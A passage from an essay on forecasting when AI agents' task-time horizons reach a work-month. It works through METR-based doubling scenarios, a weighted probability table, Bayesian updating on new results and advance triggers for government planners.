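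Lindy's law is still a useful check on people who expect a plateau next year without naming a cause. Alexander asks them either to accept a probability of about 22 per cent or to present a model of what drives the trend. Anyone who extends the trend for another twenty years should do the same, because the formula gives only a 26 per cent chance that it lasts that long.

### A worked forecast

Take METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, as the starting point and 167 hours as the threshold. The number of doublings needed is

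log₂(167/12) = 3.8

If the doubling time stays constant, the wait is 3.8 doubling times. That is 11 months if the doubling time is 89 days, 15 months if it is four months and 27 months if it is seven months.

If doublings get slower, their lengths form a geometric series. When the first takes d months and each later one takes q times as long as the one before, n doublings take

d · (qⁿ − 1)/(q − 1)

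With d = 4 and q = 1.2, the wait is 20 months. By then the doubling time has risen from four months to eight, which under Whitfill and colleagues' rule corresponds to compute growth falling from fourfold to twofold a year. With q = 0.9, as might happen if AI speeds up research, the wait is 13 months. At that value of q, the formula's output becomes infinite after 40 months, so it suits only short forecasts.

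An S-curve makes much difference here only if its ceiling is low. With a ceiling of 100 hours, the horizon never reaches 167 hours. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours and an initial doubling time of four months, it reaches 167 hours after 16 months, one month later than the exponential.

A forecaster needs weights to combine these curves. Epoch AI's out-of-sample test is evidence against the seven-month line but provides little evidence about the ceiling. The limits on money and chips are a reason to put some weight on a slowdown, and feedback from AI research is a reason to put some on an acceleration. The weights below are one reasonable judgement. In February 2026 the faster trend was about two years old, so under Lindy's law it had an even chance of changing within the next two years. The three curves that bend get 45 per cent of the total weight.

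The starting level is uncertain too. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which leaves between 5.1 and 1.3 doublings to go. A normal distribution with a mean of 3.8 doublings and a standard deviation of 1 is a rough match. If curve i produces nᵢ(t) doublings by time t and has the weight wᵢ, the probability that the horizon has reached 167 hours is

P(t) = Σ wᵢ · Φ(nᵢ(t) − 3.8)

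where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a steady four-month doubling time, for example, the 18 months to August 2027 bring 4.5 doublings. That is 0.7 more than needed, and Φ(0.7) is 76 per cent. For the curve with a ceiling of 100 hours, the probability is always zero.

| Curve | Wait in months | Weight | By Feb 2027 | By Aug 2027 | By Feb 2028 | By Feb 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
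| Doubles every 89 days | 11 | 15% | 62% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| First doubling 4 months, each later one 10% shorter | 13 | 15% | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Doubles every 4 months | 15 | 30% | 21% | 76% | 99% | 100% |
| First doubling 4 months, each later one 20% longer | 20 | 20% | 11% | 39% | 70% | 97% |
| Doubles every 7 months | 27 | 10% | 2% | 11% | 36% | 91% |
| Ceiling of 100 hours | Never | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
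| Weighted average | | 100% | 23% | 61% | 77% | 88% |

The bottom row is the forecast. The median date is about June 2027, but there is a 12 per cent chance that the horizon will not have reached a work-month by February 2029, mostly because of the possible ceiling. Someone who considers a low ceiling more likely can raise its weight and recalculate. The two forecasters then disagree about one number and can discuss their reasons for it.

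### What would change the weights

Runchey, in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, complains that METR has not said which observations would make it abandon its exponential rather than adjust the doubling time. He prefers a model that the physicist Didier Sornette developed for financial bubbles. It predicts a critical date and fails if that date passes without a change. But the model has seven parameters, and Runchey accepts that METR's record is too short to estimate them. A forecaster can meet his demand more simply by writing down what each curve predicts and how a result will change the weight given to that curve.

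Bayes' rule updates the weights by multiplying each one by the probability that its curve gave to the result, then rescaling them to add up to 100 per cent. For example, GPT-6 Astra's reported result in September 2026 was roughly 40 hours. Starting from 12 hours in February, the line that doubles every 89 days predicts 63 hours for September, and the line that doubles every seven months predicts 24. Four other curves start with a doubling time of four months. The accelerating, steady and slowing ones predict 43, 40 and 38 hours, and the one with a 100-hour ceiling predicts 31.

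Suppose the estimate of growth between the two measurements has a standard error of half a doubling. The 89-day line's weight then falls from 15 to 8 per cent, and the seven-month line's from 10 to 4. The combined weight of the three middle curves rises from 65 to 79 per cent, but their weights hardly change relative to one another, and the ceiling stays at about 10 per cent. So the new result helps determine the recent speed but not whether the curve is bending. Even these changes may be too large, since the figure for GPT-6 Astra is second-hand.

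By August 2027 the predictions are further apart: about 860 hours for the 89-day line, 270 for the steady four-month line and 140 for the slowing curve. The seven-month line and the curve with the ceiling predict 71 and 76 hours, so a forecaster could not tell them apart by the horizon alone and would have to look at what was driving the growth. Slow growth would suggest that the methods were reaching a limit if compute were still quadrupling every year, but it would fit a slower exponential if investors had cut spending.

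Sarma and colleagues recommend similar commitments for governments. They suggest that planners who expect advanced AI to arrive late revise that view if AI systems complete multiweek software projects on their own or automate more than half of AI research. Such triggers work only if someone also decides beforehand who will measure them and how. Otherwise, planners could disagree about whether a result like the rewritten toolkit counts as a multiweek project.
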